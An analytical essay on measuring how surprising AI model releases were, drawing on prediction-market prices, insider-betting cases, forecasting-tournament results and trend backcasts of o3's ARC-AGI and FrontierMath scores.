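The company announced Mythos in April 2026, so the leak preceded the announcement by five weeks at most. Measuring how surprising the model's scores or time horizon were therefore requires two baseline forecasts, one from before 26 March for the total surprise and one from just before the announcement for the surprise that remained on release day. A forecaster who had read the leak should have expected high scores but would not have known how high.

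### What market prices show the day before

On prediction markets such as Polymarket and Kalshi, people trade shares that pay $1 if an event happens and nothing if it doesn't. A price of 75 cents therefore implies a probability of about 75%.

Much of the trading on AI launches concerns dates. Shortly before GPT-5's release on 7 August 2025, Digital Money Box's *Betting Markets Suggest Open AI Will Release GPT-5 This Week* reported a 75% market probability that it would be out by 10 August, and attributed the rise to Altman's public remarks and press leaks. An event with that probability has a surprisal of only 0.4 bits. Struct's *Will GPT-5 be released on August 7?* records about $2 million of trading by 1,305 people in a market on that date alone.

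The price was even closer to certainty before the launch of GPT-5.5 in April 2026. Miller (2026), in *Market Insights on the Launch of OpenAI's GPT-5.5*, reports that the market on a release by 30 April rose from 98% to 100% within a day. An event priced at 98% has a surprisal of 0.03 bits, so traders learned almost nothing new about the date from the launch, although Miller presents the rise as a surge of confidence.

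None of these prices show what level of performance traders expected from the models. An analyst would need a market on scores for that, and such markets can be tiny. Orrery's *Will the next Google Gemini Flash model added to the Arena Leaderboard* tracks a market on whether Google's next small model would start with at least 1490 points on a leaderboard that ranks chatbots by users' votes. The price was 81 cents, but only about $828 was available to trade against, so a single modest bet could have moved it a long way. Orrery, which analyses market data, warns that prices are unreliable when less than $1,000 is available.

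Well-funded score markets would provide a forecast distribution. Suppose traders price a debut of at least 1470 at 95 cents, at least 1490 at 81 cents and at least 1510 at 40 cents. These prices imply a 14% chance of a score between 1470 and 1490 and a 41% chance of one between 1490 and 1510. If the probability is spread evenly within the second range, the median is about 1505. A debut of 1520 would be above the 60th percentile, which is not very surprising.

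In *ForesightFlow* (2026), Nechepurenko proposes an Information Leakage Score, the fraction of a market's total price move that happens before the public can observe the event. In a simple version of the calculation, if a share opens at 20 cents, trades at 65 cents just before the announcement and ends at $1, then 45 cents of the 80-cent rise, or 56%, came before the announcement.

The full method is hard to apply. *Empirical Evaluation of Deadline-Resolved Information Leakage on Documented Polymarket Insider Cases* (2026) describes an attempt on 18 markets about Iran. Only one met all the conditions, such as a complete price history and a reliable time for the event. AI launches have clearer times because companies announce them. But the public may have read leaks and interviews for weeks beforehand, so a high share would not prove that insiders were trading.

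### Staff who bet on private knowledge

OpenAI fired an employee in early 2026 for using its confidential information on prediction markets. Slashdot's *OpenAI Fires an Employee For Prediction Market Insider Trading* quotes a report by Wired, which learned of the case from an internal message by Fidji Simo, OpenAI's head of applications. OpenAI did not disclose the employee's identity or the bets, so outsiders cannot tell whether the bets concerned a model launch.

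The same report describes an analysis by Unusual Whales, a financial data company. Polymarket records trades under pseudonyms on a public ledger, which the analysts searched for new accounts that made large, well-timed bets on OpenAI. They flagged 77 positions in 60 accounts, going back to March 2023. Some were bets on when GPT-5 and the video generator Sora would be released. In the 40 hours before OpenAI launched its web browser, 13 accounts with no trading history bet $309,486 on the correct outcome.

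The cluster is suspicious, but many people open accounts to bet on a famous product, and some of them will be lucky. To judge how unlikely the pattern was, an analyst would also need to count the new accounts that bet on the wrong date. The same caution applies to bets on the release of GPT-5.2 on 11 December 2025. The Information's *Polymarket Bets on OpenAI, Google Raise Insider Trading Suspicions* found that four accounts together made over $13,000 by betting that OpenAI would release a model by 13 December. Leaks to the press could have prompted these bets.

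In the largest alleged case, which did not involve a model, American prosecutors charged a Google software engineer with fraud and money laundering on 27 May 2026. The U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York alleges in *Google Employee Charged With Insider Trading* that he used an internal tool to look up confidential data, risked about $2.75 million on Polymarket between October and December 2025, and made about $1.2 million. According to Fortune (2026), the data came from "Year in Search", Google's annual list of popular searches. In September, Slashdot's *Google Engineer Accused of Polymarket Insider Trading Says He Was Just Gambling* (2026) reported that his lawyers had asked the court to dismiss the charges. The case is relevant to AI launches because many employees can also see a model's scores before the company publishes them.

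Insiders may nevertheless account for only a small part of price movements. *Information Leakage at Population Scale* (2026) summarises a study by Gómez-Cram and colleagues of 1.72 million Polymarket accounts. About 3% of the accounts, or some 54,000, were responsible for most of the movement of prices towards the right answer. The researchers identified 1,950 accounts as possible traders on secret information, equivalent to less than 4% of the 54,000. Insiders' share of the influence could be larger if they bet more heavily than other traders. Still, skilled outsiders reading the same rumours would often produce a similar price rise before a launch.

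### The rules of the platforms and the laboratories

Prediction-market platforms once courted people with inside information and described their bets as a "signal", according to Gizmodo's *The Great Insider Trading Reckoning Reportedly Hits OpenAI*. But on 23 March 2026, Polymarket and Kalshi both announced measures against insider trading, according to Venable's *Kalshi and Polymarket Move to Curb Insider Trading Amid Regulatory Scrutiny* (2026).

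Polymarket's new rules are close to the opposing reader's argument about promises. PYMNTS's *Polymarket Updates Rulebook to Block Insider Bets* lists three bans:

- Traders may not use confidential information if doing so would break a duty of trust to someone else.
- They may not use a tip from a person whom they know the rules would bar from making the trade.
- They may not bet on an event if they have enough authority or influence to affect its outcome.

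The last ban would cover an executive who can choose a launch date, even one who has not chosen it yet. The rules also apply to Polymarket's offshore exchange, where most of its trading takes place, according to Bloomberg Government's *Polymarket, Kalshi Take On Insider Trading as Scrutiny Grows* (2026).

Fortune (2026) reports that Kalshi had earlier punished an insider, a video editor for the YouTube star MrBeast, with a two-year suspension and a $20,000 fine over about $4,000 of trades. Kalshi also alerted federal regulators. Polymarket may find its rules harder to enforce, since its public ledger shows the trades but not the traders' names.

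OpenAI explicitly bans using confidential information to bet on prediction markets. For *Companies largely quiet over insider trading on prediction markets* (2026), Semafor asked more than 100 businesses, including law firms and banks, about their policies, and few had a rule that mentioned prediction markets. Google did not comment. A general ban on using company secrets for personal gain may still cover such bets.

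If the new rules keep insiders out, market prices just before a launch will contain less private information. The same model would then cause a larger release-day surprise than it would have in 2025, even if the pace of AI progress had not changed. Analysts who compare surprises across years should allow for this.

### How much to believe a rumour

A rumour should change a forecast according to how much more often the source makes such claims when they are true than when they are false. Suppose an anonymous account claims that the next model will be far above the trend. The account made the same claim before 4 of the 5 earlier models that were far above the trend and before 3 of the 10 that were not. The claim is therefore about 2.7 times as likely (0.8 ÷ 0.3) if the model is far above the trend. A forecaster who gave that outcome a 30% chance before the rumour should raise it to 53%.

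An account that predicts a breakthrough before every launch should not change the forecast, even though it will have predicted all five exceptional models. It makes the same claim whether or not the next model is exceptional. To judge a source, a forecaster needs to know its false alarms as well as its successes, and followers tend to remember the successes.

Fifteen launches is a short record, and a few lucky guesses could account for it. One common correction is to add an imaginary success and an imaginary failure to each group. The rates become 5 in 7 and 4 in 12, which lowers the ratio to 2.1, so the forecaster's probability should rise only to 48%. The record must also be about the right subject, because someone who is reliable about launch dates may have seen the company's calendar but no benchmark scores.

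Rumours can overlap just as benchmark results do. Three accounts with the record above, each with its own contact in the company, would justify raising the probability from 30% to 89%. If two of them are copying the third, the probability should rise only to 53%, as it would for one account.

A forecaster can count the same leak twice by raising an estimate because of the leak and then again because a prediction market moved in response to it. Before the release of GPT-5.5, for example, Value The Markets' *Market Odds Surge for GPT-5.5 Release Amid Speculation and Leaks* reported a price of 93 cents for an announcement that day, although the leak behind it came from a source with low credibility.

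### When a false rumour raises the bar

For a rumour about a specific score, the forecaster can average two cases. Suppose the forecast is 70% and a source claims that the model has scored 90%. The forecaster thinks it 60% likely that the source has seen the real result and otherwise ignores the claim. The new expectation is

$$0.6 \times 90 + 0.4 \times 70 = 82$$

Suppose a forecaster expects a model to score 82% on a benchmark, because they give a 60% chance to a rumour that it will score 90% and otherwise expect 70%. If the rumour is true, the model beats the forecast by 8 points. If the rumour is false and the model scores 70%, it falls 12 points short. The average surprise is 0.6 × 8 − 0.4 × 12 = 0, so the forecast is unbiased given those odds.

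The model performed exactly as forecasters had expected before the rumour, so the 12-point disappointment is evidence about the source and not about AI progress. Readers who believed the rumour completely would have overestimated the result by 20 points, and they might conclude that progress had stalled. The forecast from before the rumour is the better baseline for judging the pace of progress, while the final forecast is the right one for explaining how people reacted on launch day.

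## The 2022 existential-risk tournament, scored in 2025

How surprising a result is depends on who made the forecast it is compared with, and when. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament put the same questions to superforecasters and to specialists in AI, nuclear weapons, biological threats and climate change. It ran from June to October and had 169 participants, about half from each group. By mid-2025 the institute knew the answers to 38 of the 172 questions and could compare the two groups' accuracy.

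Superforecasters are generalists who had earned a strong, measured record of accuracy on questions such as who would win a foreign election or what gold would cost, usually within a year or two. The tournament could test, among other things, whether that skill carries over to AI.

### Four stages of forecasting and argument

Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, described the design in an interview with Rodriguez and Harris (2024), *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*:

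1. Each person forecast alone, without seeing anyone else's numbers.
2. Superforecasters joined teams of superforecasters, experts joined teams of experts from all the subjects, and everyone revised their forecasts.
3. The organisers merged the teams, so that superforecasters and experts had to argue with each other.
4. Each team read the other teams' forecasts and could revise again.

Participants also wrote more than five million words explaining their reasons. Everyone answered the questions about human extinction, but the organisers required each person to answer only a random selection of the 45 shorter-run questions. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, the tournament rewarded accurate forecasts and arguments that made other people's forecasts more accurate.

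The experts were not a representative sample of their fields. Readers commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* note that 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. About 42% of the experts had attended a meetup for effective altruism, a movement in which many people worry about AI, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. The work was also slow; one participant recalled spending about 90 minutes on a single first forecast and often waiting more than a week for feedback.

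### The AI results in bits

The institute reports the probability each group assigned to the actual results on three benchmarks and at the International Mathematical Olympiad. One of the benchmarks, QuALITY, consists of multiple-choice questions about long texts. The table converts each probability to surprisal.

| Result | Superforecasters' probability | Bits | Experts' probability | Bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
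| MATH score | 9.3% | 3.4 | 21.4% | 2.2 |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 3.8 | 25% | 2.0 |
| QuALITY score | 20.1% | 2.3 | 43.5% | 1.2 |
| Olympiad gold by 2025 | 2.3% | 5.4 | 8.6% | 3.5 |
| Average | 9.7% | 3.7 | 24.6% | 2.2 |

The benchmark figures are almost certainly probabilities of a score at least as high as the actual one, because the chance of any exact score would be much smaller. On this measure, even a score at the forecast median gets 1 bit, and a well-calibrated forecaster would average about 1.4 bits over many questions. The experts' 2.2 bits are therefore only moderately bad, but the superforecasters' 3.7 bits are much worse. The QuALITY score was close to the middle of the experts' distribution.

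Both groups underestimated AI progress on all four questions, but the experts did so by less. Steinhardt had expected this in August 2023, when he used the latest Metaculus forecasts as a stand-in for the still unknown 2024 scores. *AI forecasting two years in* reports that Metaculus users then gave a 50% chance that the 2024 MMLU score would be above the superforecasters' 95th percentile, and a 30% chance that it would be above the experts'. The final score had a 7.2% probability under the superforecasters' forecast, so it was probably just below their 95th percentile, a slightly smaller miss than Steinhardt had feared.

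### Why the bits cannot simply be added

The superforecasters' four surprisals add up to 15.0 bits and the experts' to 9.0. If the four results were independent, these totals would correspond to joint probabilities of about 1 in 32,000 and 1 in 500, but AI scores tend to rise together.

At the other extreme, the four results might be so closely linked that Olympiad gold by 2025 would guarantee the three high benchmark scores. The probability of all four would then equal the lowest individual probability, and the combined surprisal would be 5.4 bits for the superforecasters and 3.5 for the experts. The true values lie between these extremes if the results are positively related, but they can't be calculated because the participants forecast each question separately, not in combination.

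Another problem is that averaging probabilities across forecasters can make a group's surprisal much lower than its typical member's. If one forecaster gave the MATH score a probability of 1% and another gave it 17.6%, their average probability is 9.3%, which gives a surprisal of 3.4 bits. Their individual surprisals are 6.6 and 2.5 bits, which average 4.6.

Small probabilities also strongly affect the total surprisal, and people find them hard to state. If the superforecasters had given Olympiad gold 1% instead of 2.3%, their surprisal would have been 1.2 bits higher. In a public survey that the institute ran alongside the tournament, people's estimates of extinction risk were about six orders of magnitude lower when they answered in odds instead of percentages. An employee of the institute thought the answer format probably affected the tournament's participants less, since superforecasters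 are used to probabilities and most experts had already thought carefully about the questions.

### One missed paper

In the first stage, around July 2022, the superforecasters' 95th percentile for the best MATH score in 2024 was 55%. Google's Minerva had just scored 50.3%, and the 2024 record could not be lower than that, so their forecast allowed for almost no progress in two years. Steinhardt attributes the low forecast to the superforecasters' failure to anticipate Minerva, though some may have run out of time. The experts' first forecasts were much higher, but he notes they may simply have seen the paper before the deadline.

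Learning about Minerva should change a forecast in two ways. It rules out every score below 50.3%, and it is evidence that progress is faster than the forecaster had thought. A rough calculation isolates the first effect. If the superforecasters' first forecast was a normal curve with a median of 30%, removing everything below 50.3% and rescaling the rest gives a median of 56% and a 95th percentile of 70%. This forecast would still have been far too low, since the record reached 69.6% by June 2023, a year before the question's deadline.

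The superforecasters changed their forecast by much more than that. By August 2023 the Metaculus median for the 2024 score was 88.9%, and Metaculus users gave about a 25% chance that the score would exceed the superforecasters' final 95th percentile. That percentile must have been higher than 88.9%, so it was at least 34 points above its first-stage value. One participant cited the 2021 contest's miss on MATH as "a warning to not underestimate future progress".

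The surprisal of the 2024 score is more than 4.3 bits under the first-stage forecast and 3.4 bits under the final one. Part of the larger figure comes from information the superforecasters had not yet read, so the first-stage forecast would be a poor baseline for judging how fast AI improved after July 2022.

Discussion did not always improve the forecasts. A commenter on a 2023 Planned Obsolescence post noted that, after talking to other participants, the experts lowered their forecasts for the cost of the most expensive AI training run in 2030, while the superforecasters raised theirs slightly. The two groups ended at roughly $100 million to $180 million. The post itself predicted that the cost would probably exceed $1 billion by 2025. For 2024, the superforecasters forecast $35 million and the experts $65 million, and in September 2024 Karger expected both to prove too low. He also regretted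 that too few people had answered the shorter-run questions at both the beginning and the end to measure whether the two groups' forecasts had converged.

### Olympiad gold in July 2025

The International Mathematical Olympiad is an annual contest for school students, where roughly the top 50 win gold medals. AI systems, including one from Google DeepMind, reached gold-medal standard in July 2025. The superforecasters had given this about a 1 in 43 chance and the experts about 1 in 12, making it the biggest surprise of the four for both groups.

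The organisers asked for the year in which an AI would first win gold, so the low probabilities show that participants expected it later, not that they thought it impossible.

Most of the surprise at an AI winning gold had disappeared before the 2025 International Math Olympiad. On Manifold, a website where people bet play money, the market *Will an AI win a gold medal on International Math Olympiad* was at 69% at one point before it closed and at 52% after more betting. At those prices, a gold medal has a surprisal of 0.5 and 0.9 bits, compared with 5.4 bits for the superforecasters of 2022 and 3.5 for the experts.

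The comparison is rough because the traders were different people and the market's rules were specific to one contest. An AI had to work within the students' time limits, and reliable publications had to report the result within a month. But the prices suggest that someone who had followed AI closely until 2025 should have been only mildly surprised in July, while someone who still held their 2022 forecast should have been astonished.

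### Accuracy over all 38 questions

The experts' advantage on AI did not extend to the whole tournament. Across all 38 questions, the most and least accurate groups of participants differed by 0.18 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant. Both groups did far better than a sample of educated members of the public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, or at about the 3rd percentile.

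Two climate questions help explain why the groups were about equally accurate overall. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the experts' was $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide directly from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the superforecasters had forecast 0.32 million and the experts 0.60 million. The experts expected more technological change than the superforecasters did in both AI and climate technology, which made them more accurate about the first and less accurate about the second.

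Individual participants also failed to beat two simple rules, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. The institute explains that these rules were hard to beat because many questions were about unlikely events, which did not happen, or about quantities that change slowly.

The result is weak evidence about AI benchmarks, where scores change quickly. Applied to MATH in October 2022, the no-change rule would have predicted 50.3% for 2024. By then the record was between 69.6% and 94.8%, so the rule was wrong by more than 19 points. The experts' median of about 80% was wrong by less than 15 points. The trend rule can also predict impossible scores. MATH scores had risen by about 2.9 points a month up to Minerva, and two more years at that rate would have taken the record to 120%.

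Taking the median of the participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, like moving from the 50th percentile to the 84th. There was weak evidence that these medians beat the no-change rule, but they did not beat the trend.

Taking the median cancels errors that differ from person to person, but not an error that everyone shares. If each of 80 forecasters has a personal error of about 10 points and they all share an error of about 5, a typical individual is off by about 11 points and the median by about 5. The AI forecasts seem to contain a shared error, since both groups' forecasts were too low on all four questions.

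### Whose prior to use

For AI benchmarks, the tournament results favour the experts. Someone who had thought the two groups equally likely to have the better AI forecasts should now put the probability that the experts' were better at 79% (about 4 to 1) if the four results were as closely linked as possible, and at 98% (65 to 1) if they were independent.

This calculation compares only two sets of forecasts from one year. It doesn't show that AI specialists in general predict better than superforecasters, because the experts who stayed to the end were an unusual group and some of their advantage may have come from reading one paper earlier.

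An analyst who doesn't want to choose between the two groups can average their probabilities. The average is at least half of the better group's probability, so its surprisal is at most 1 bit higher than that group's. For Olympiad gold, the average is 5.45%, or 4.2 bits.

Accuracy on short-run questions does not help in this way with long-run risk. The median expert on AI put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. The institute compared participants' accuracy with their estimates of this and other long-run risks and found that all the correlations were close to zero.

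Karger had predicted such an inconclusive result in 2024. He found that the third of participants most worried about AI and the third least worried had made much the same short-run forecasts, so the outcomes could hardly favour either group. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, likewise found that people with strong fears about AI made extreme forecasts only about the distant future. They also found that four months of discussion hardly changed either side's views.

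A follow-up project looked for short-run questions that would separate the camps. Its 22 participants included some who put the risk of an AI catastrophe at about 25% and others who put it at about 0.1%. They each spent perhaps 50 to 100 hours on the subject and said how their views would change if particular events happened by 2030. Learning the answer to the most informative question would, on average, have narrowed the gap of roughly 25 percentage points by only about one point.

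One of the tournament's questions is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by 2030 that artificial general intelligence exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the experts 9%. If it happens, someone who trusts the two groups equally should become 90% confident in the experts' forecast, but if it doesn't, that confidence should fall only from 50% to 48%.

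## OpenAI's o3 in December 2024: estimating expectations nobody recorded

On 20 December 2024, OpenAI announced o3, a model that works through long chains of reasoning before it answers. It scored 25.2% on FrontierMath, where the previous best was 2.0%, and up to 87.5% on ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles. Analysts had written forecasts to compare with the result of every question in the 2022 tournament, but few people had published a dated forecast of either o3 score. Analysts therefore have to estimate what a well-informed person should have expected on 19 December, and the available methods give very different answers.

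### What the announced scores measured

Each ARC-AGI-1 puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver must find the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second. Most people find the puzzles easy. ARC Prize, the organisation behind the benchmark, offers a grand prize to the first efficient, open-source system that scores 85%. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) reports results for two settings, which differ in how many times the model tried each puzzle.

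| Attempts per puzzle | Cost per unpublished puzzle | Score on 100 unpublished puzzles | Score on 400 published puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | $26 | 75.7% | 82.8% |
| 1,024 | $4,560 | 87.5% | 91.5% |

ARC Prize's public leaderboard allows entrants to spend up to $10,000 on a test. The 75.7% run cost $2,680 and became the record, while the 87.5% run cost $456,000 and did not qualify. A forecasting question about whether any system would reach 85% by the end of 2024 would therefore have resolved differently depending on whether it included this spending limit.

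OpenAI had also trained this version of o3 on three quarters of the benchmark's published training puzzles, and ARC Prize had not tested a version without that training. The o3 released in April 2025 was a different model. *ARC-AGI-2* (2025) reports that it scored 53.0% at its medium setting, slightly below the 56.0% of the ARChitects, a team in ARC Prize's 2024 competition, so it did not break the record on that measure.

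The FrontierMath score has similar weaknesses. The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3* reports that OpenAI had paid for the benchmark and had seen many of its problems and solutions before the announcement. OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on them, and Epoch AI, which built FrontierMath, held back some problems for its own tests. Epoch's lead mathematician thought the reported score was accurate but could not vouch for it until Epoch had tested the model.

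Epoch published a score of about 10% for the released o3 on 18 April 2025, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s o3*. Both the model and the set of problems had changed since December, so the lower score does not show that the earlier one was false. But the choice of score makes a large difference to measured surprise, because on the logit scale the rise from 2.0% to 25.2% is 2.8 units and the rise from 2.0% to 10% is 1.7.

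Readers could also misjudge what a score of 25% on FrontierMath implied. *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results* describes failed attempts to get o3-mini to solve even one recent problem from the International Mathematical Olympiad, although this smaller model appeared to score about as well as o3 on FrontierMath when it could run code. Someone who had expected a model with a 25% score to do well at the Olympiad should have changed their view of the benchmark as well as of the model.

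### Old questions and dated statements

The best evidence of what people expected is what they wrote at the time. A few forecasting questions were about related results. In *What will be the level of accuracy achieved by the first prize* (2024), opened on 14 June 2024, Good Judgment Open asked for the winning score in that year's ARC Prize competition. The AI Digest's annual survey was open when o3 appeared, but it covered scores at the end of 2025.

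Questions like these can still set limits on a missing forecast. Manifold's *Will the ARC-AGI grand prize be claimed by end of 2025?* is a play-money market on a prize that a closed model such as o3 could not win. Any team that won the prize would have scored 85%, so someone who gave the prize a 30% chance should have given at least a 30% chance that some system would reach that score by the end of 2025. The chance of reaching it by the end of 2024 could be anything up to the chance for 2025, and the prize market's price doesn't show how much lower it should be. A Manifold trader had also opened a version that allowed closed models, which would be a much better baseline.

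Statements in words are easier to find. In September 2024, ARC Prize wrote in its *3-Month Update* (2024) that progress on the benchmark "had been decelerating" when the competition began in June. On 18 December, two days before the o3 announcement, its *2024 Progress on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) still carried the slogan "New ideas still needed". After the announcement, ARC Prize wrote that "all intuition about AI capabilities will need to get updated". The organisers had evidently not expected such a score so soon. But they had built a contest on the idea that existing methods would fail, so their surprise is weak evidence of what other specialists expected.

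*We are in a new paradigm of AI progress* describes a less gloomy view, which its writer held earlier in December 2024. People felt that AI progress had stalled, but the writer argued that models had improved a great deal on technical benchmarks that most people never looked at. A reader who shared this view should have found o3 less surprising than someone who judged progress by everyday use.

Epoch AI's *2024 Impact Report* describes interviews about FrontierMath with three Fields Medal-winning mathematicians and an Olympiad expert. They expected AI to need several years to solve the hardest problems in the set. o3's score of 25.2% doesn't contradict them, because o3 could have earned it on the easier problems. Journalists who compared the experts' forecast with this score were comparing a forecast about part of the benchmark with a result on all of it.

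### Fitting a curve to the ARC-AGI-1 record

A backcast is a reconstruction, made afterwards, of what the data available before a release would have predicted. The simplest kind takes the scores from before the release and extends the trend. The record on ARC-AGI-1 rose as follows:

- **Mid-2020:** 17.0%, by the winner of the first ARC competition.
- **June 2024:** 34%, the record when the ARC Prize competition started.
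- **Mid-July 2024:** 41%, according to ARC Prize's *Community Newsletter 3*.
- **2 August 2024:** 43%, according to ARC Prize's *Community Newsletter 5* (2024).
- **10 November 2024:** 56.0%, by the ARChitects, dated to the competition's deadline.

Let *d* be the number of days since 11 June 2024, when the competition opened. The straight line that best fits the four scores from 2024 is

$$\text{score} = 35.1 + 0.140\,d$$

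On 20 December, *d* was 192, so the line gives 62.0%. A logistic curve, which flattens as it approaches 0% and 100%, is a straight line on the logit scale. Its best fit is

$$\text{logit(score)} = -0.609 + 0.00573\,d$$

and it also gives 62.0%. The two curves agree because a logistic curve is nearly straight between about 20% and 80%.

The curves differ more on dates. The line reaches 87.5% in June 2025 and the logistic curve at the end of August. By this measure, o3's top score came six to eight months early and its 75.7% score three to four months early.

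ARC Prize's *Community Newsletter 6* (2024) provides a rough check on the line. It announced a "13% increase" in the record on 30 August. If this meant 13 points above June's 34%, the record was 47%. If it meant 13% more than July's 41%, the record was 46%. Both are close to the line's value for that day, 46%.

The four scores are all within about a point of the line, so the standard 90% prediction interval is roughly 56% to 68%. This is far too narrow because it accounts only for how much the scores scatter around the line, not for the possibility that the line is the wrong shape or that somebody will invent a new method. A more realistic width comes from the forecasts that Epoch AI compared with the 2025 results. The median forecasts missed by about 10 points on average, which corresponds to a normal distribution with a standard deviation of about 13.

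The table compares o3's two scores with distributions of this width centred on the straight-line forecasts. The last two rows replace the record with the scores of general-purpose language models that had no special program built around them. GPT-4o scored 5% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 14%. OpenAI's o1-pro, from the same series of reasoning models as o3, scored 23.3% at its low setting.

| Scores used | Line | Logistic curve | Percentile of 75.7% | Percentile of 87.5% |
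|---|---|---|---|---|
| Record, June to 2 August 2024 | 68% | 69% | 72 | 93 |
| Record, June to 10 November 2024 | 62% | 62% | 85 | 97 |
| Record, 2020 to 10 November 2024 | 46% | 47% | 99 | 99.9 |
| Language models of 2024, without o1 | 57% | 97% | 92 | 99 |
| Language models of 2024, with o1 | 25% | 27% | Over 99.99 | Over 99.99 |

The cut-off date changes the answer because the record rose quickly in summer and more slowly in autumn. A line fitted only to scores up to 2 August would have predicted 61% for 10 November, 5 points too high. If an analyst accepts only scores that ARC Prize had verified on its public leaderboard by 18 December, developer Jeremy Berman's 53.6% replaces the ARChitects' 56.0%. The line then predicts 55%, and o3's 87.5% moves to the 99th percentile.

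The starting date matters even more. The fit that begins in 2020 gives 46% for December 2024, which is impossible because the record had already passed that level. An analyst who overlooked this could conclude that o3 was a one-in-a-thousand event.

The forecasts without o1 rest on two models released 38 days apart. Extrapolating the difference between their scores with the logistic curve gives a forecast of 97%, and adding o1 lowers it to 27%. Neither figure is worth much as a forecast, but the lower one is an answer to a reasonable question about what to expect from a new language model working without a purpose-built search program. Berman's system had such a program, which used Claude 3.5 Sonnet to write up to 500 small programs per puzzle, tested them on the examples and improved the best ones. Compared with earlier language models working without such a search, o3 was an enormous surprise,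 because it scored more than three times as high as o1-pro.

The choice of puzzles can also make scores hard to compare. *On the “ARC-AGI” $1 Million Reasoning Challenge* recounts how, in June 2024, an AI researcher announced that a colleague had reached 51% and beaten the record of 34%. The 51% came from the published puzzles, but the 34% came from a private set. The backcast above also mixes puzzle sets. Its scores from June to August 2024 come from the private set, and the rest, including o3's, come from a third set that the organisers call semi-private.

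Records also rise in steps, usually when someone releases a new system, and smooth curves don't show this. On most days, the best forecast of tomorrow's record is today's record. By 19 December, OpenAI was near the end of a twelve-day series of announcements, so a forecaster might have given a 40% chance to a major new model before the end of the year. If that model's score followed the most generous distribution in the table, centred on 68%, the overall chance of a score of at least 75.7% was about 11% (3.1 bits), and the chance of at least 87.5% was about 3% (5.2 bits). On these assumptions, the official record of 75.7% was a moderate surprise and the expensive 87.5% result was a large one.

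Both surprise estimates should be smaller for people who knew that a large combination of low-compute competition entries could already score 81% on the private set. ARC Prize mentioned this in its o3 announcement. Nobody had entered such a combination, so it did not count as a record, but it showed that the benchmark was close to being solved, whatever OpenAI did.

### The trend across many benchmarks

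A single benchmark with five scores gives a poor trend, so researchers have tried combining many. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put 179 models and 38 benchmarks on one scale with the formula

$$\text{score}(m,b) = \sigma\big(\alpha_b\,(C_m - D_b)\big)$$

Here *C<sub>m</sub>* is the capability of model *m*, *D<sub>b</sub>* is the difficulty of benchmark *b*, and α<sub>*b*</sub> is how steeply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. The function σ, the inverse of the logit, turns any number into a score between 0% and 100%. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. Epoch AI uses the same approach for its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which gives each model a single score.

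On this scale, o1 has a capability of 2.28 and the released o3 has 2.51, both at their high settings. The best models have improved by about 0.55 units a year, so the gain of 0.23 equals about five months of progress at that rate. OpenAI released the two models about four months apart, so the released o3 was close to the trend, although the trend was fitted partly to these same models.

The result again depends on the cut-off. When Ho and colleagues allowed the trend to change once, they found that it sped up in spring 2024, from 0.35 units a year to 0.69. At the earlier rate, the step from o1 to o3 would have taken nearly eight months. But their test also detected a change, on average, in 38% of simulated histories that had none, so the acceleration is plausible but uncertain.

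Ho and colleagues also ran their own backcast. A straight line fitted to the data up to the start of September 2024 would have slightly underestimated progress over the following year. They chose that date as the most pessimistic possible, just before OpenAI introduced reasoning models. If that is the worst case, trend-fitting on a broad index does fairly well, even when it does badly on a particular benchmark.

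It does worst on benchmarks that are still near zero, as FrontierMath was in December 2024. If every model scores about 2% or less, the data contain almost no information about α<sub>*b*</sub>. For example, if the best model scores 2% on two benchmarks, one with α<sub>*b*</sub> equal to 3 and the other with 12, a capability gain of 0.23 raises the first score to 4% and the second to 24%. Nobody could have known beforehand which of the two FrontierMath was more like.

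### How quickly other benchmarks rose

FrontierMath was about six weeks old when OpenAI announced o3, so a forecaster can estimate its expected progress from older benchmarks. The records on LAMBADA and MATH, the two fast examples that came up after Minerva's result, rose by about 3.5 and 2.7 points a month. At those rates, FrontierMath's record would have been 6% or 7%, so o3's 25.2% looks like a large surprise.

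The same rates give 39% to 49% for the end of 2025, when the actual score was 40.7%. A forecaster using this method in November 2024 would have been badly wrong about December but nearly right about the end of 2025. On FrontierMath, o3 mainly brought forward a rise that a forecaster would have expected from the pace of fast-moving benchmarks.

Forecasts based on benchmarks with slower progress are very different. ARC-AGI-1 dates from 2019, and its record was still only 34% in June 2024. A forecaster who had applied the LAMBADA rate to it would have expected nearly full marks by 2022. A forecast based on both kinds of precedent has a very wide range.

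The method can also overshoot once scores are high. According to Epoch AI, some people in the AI Digest's survey forecast about 90% on SWE-bench Verified because they thought it was on the steep part of its curve, where scores usually rise quickly toward the maximum. The score stopped at 80.9%. Epoch found no convincing explanation, since probably only 5% to 10% of the questions were flawed and various models had together solved 87% of the problems.

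### Predicting from computing power

Scaling laws predict a model's performance from its training compute, and OpenAI had used them to predict GPT-4's loss, but they were little help in predicting o3's performance. OpenAI had not published o3's training compute, and the gains came largely from how the model used computing power while answering. ARC Prize argued that a bigger GPT-4 could never have reached o3's scores, since the ARC-AGI-1 score had risen only from 0% to 5% in the four years of scaling from GPT-3 to GPT-4o.

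After the release, forecasters could use o3's two scores to estimate a scaling law for the computing used to answer questions. About 172 times as much computing raised the score by 11.8 points, or 1.6 points per doubling. A forecaster who had known this rate on 19 December still could not have predicted the results without o3's score at the lower-compute setting, and that score was the surprising part.

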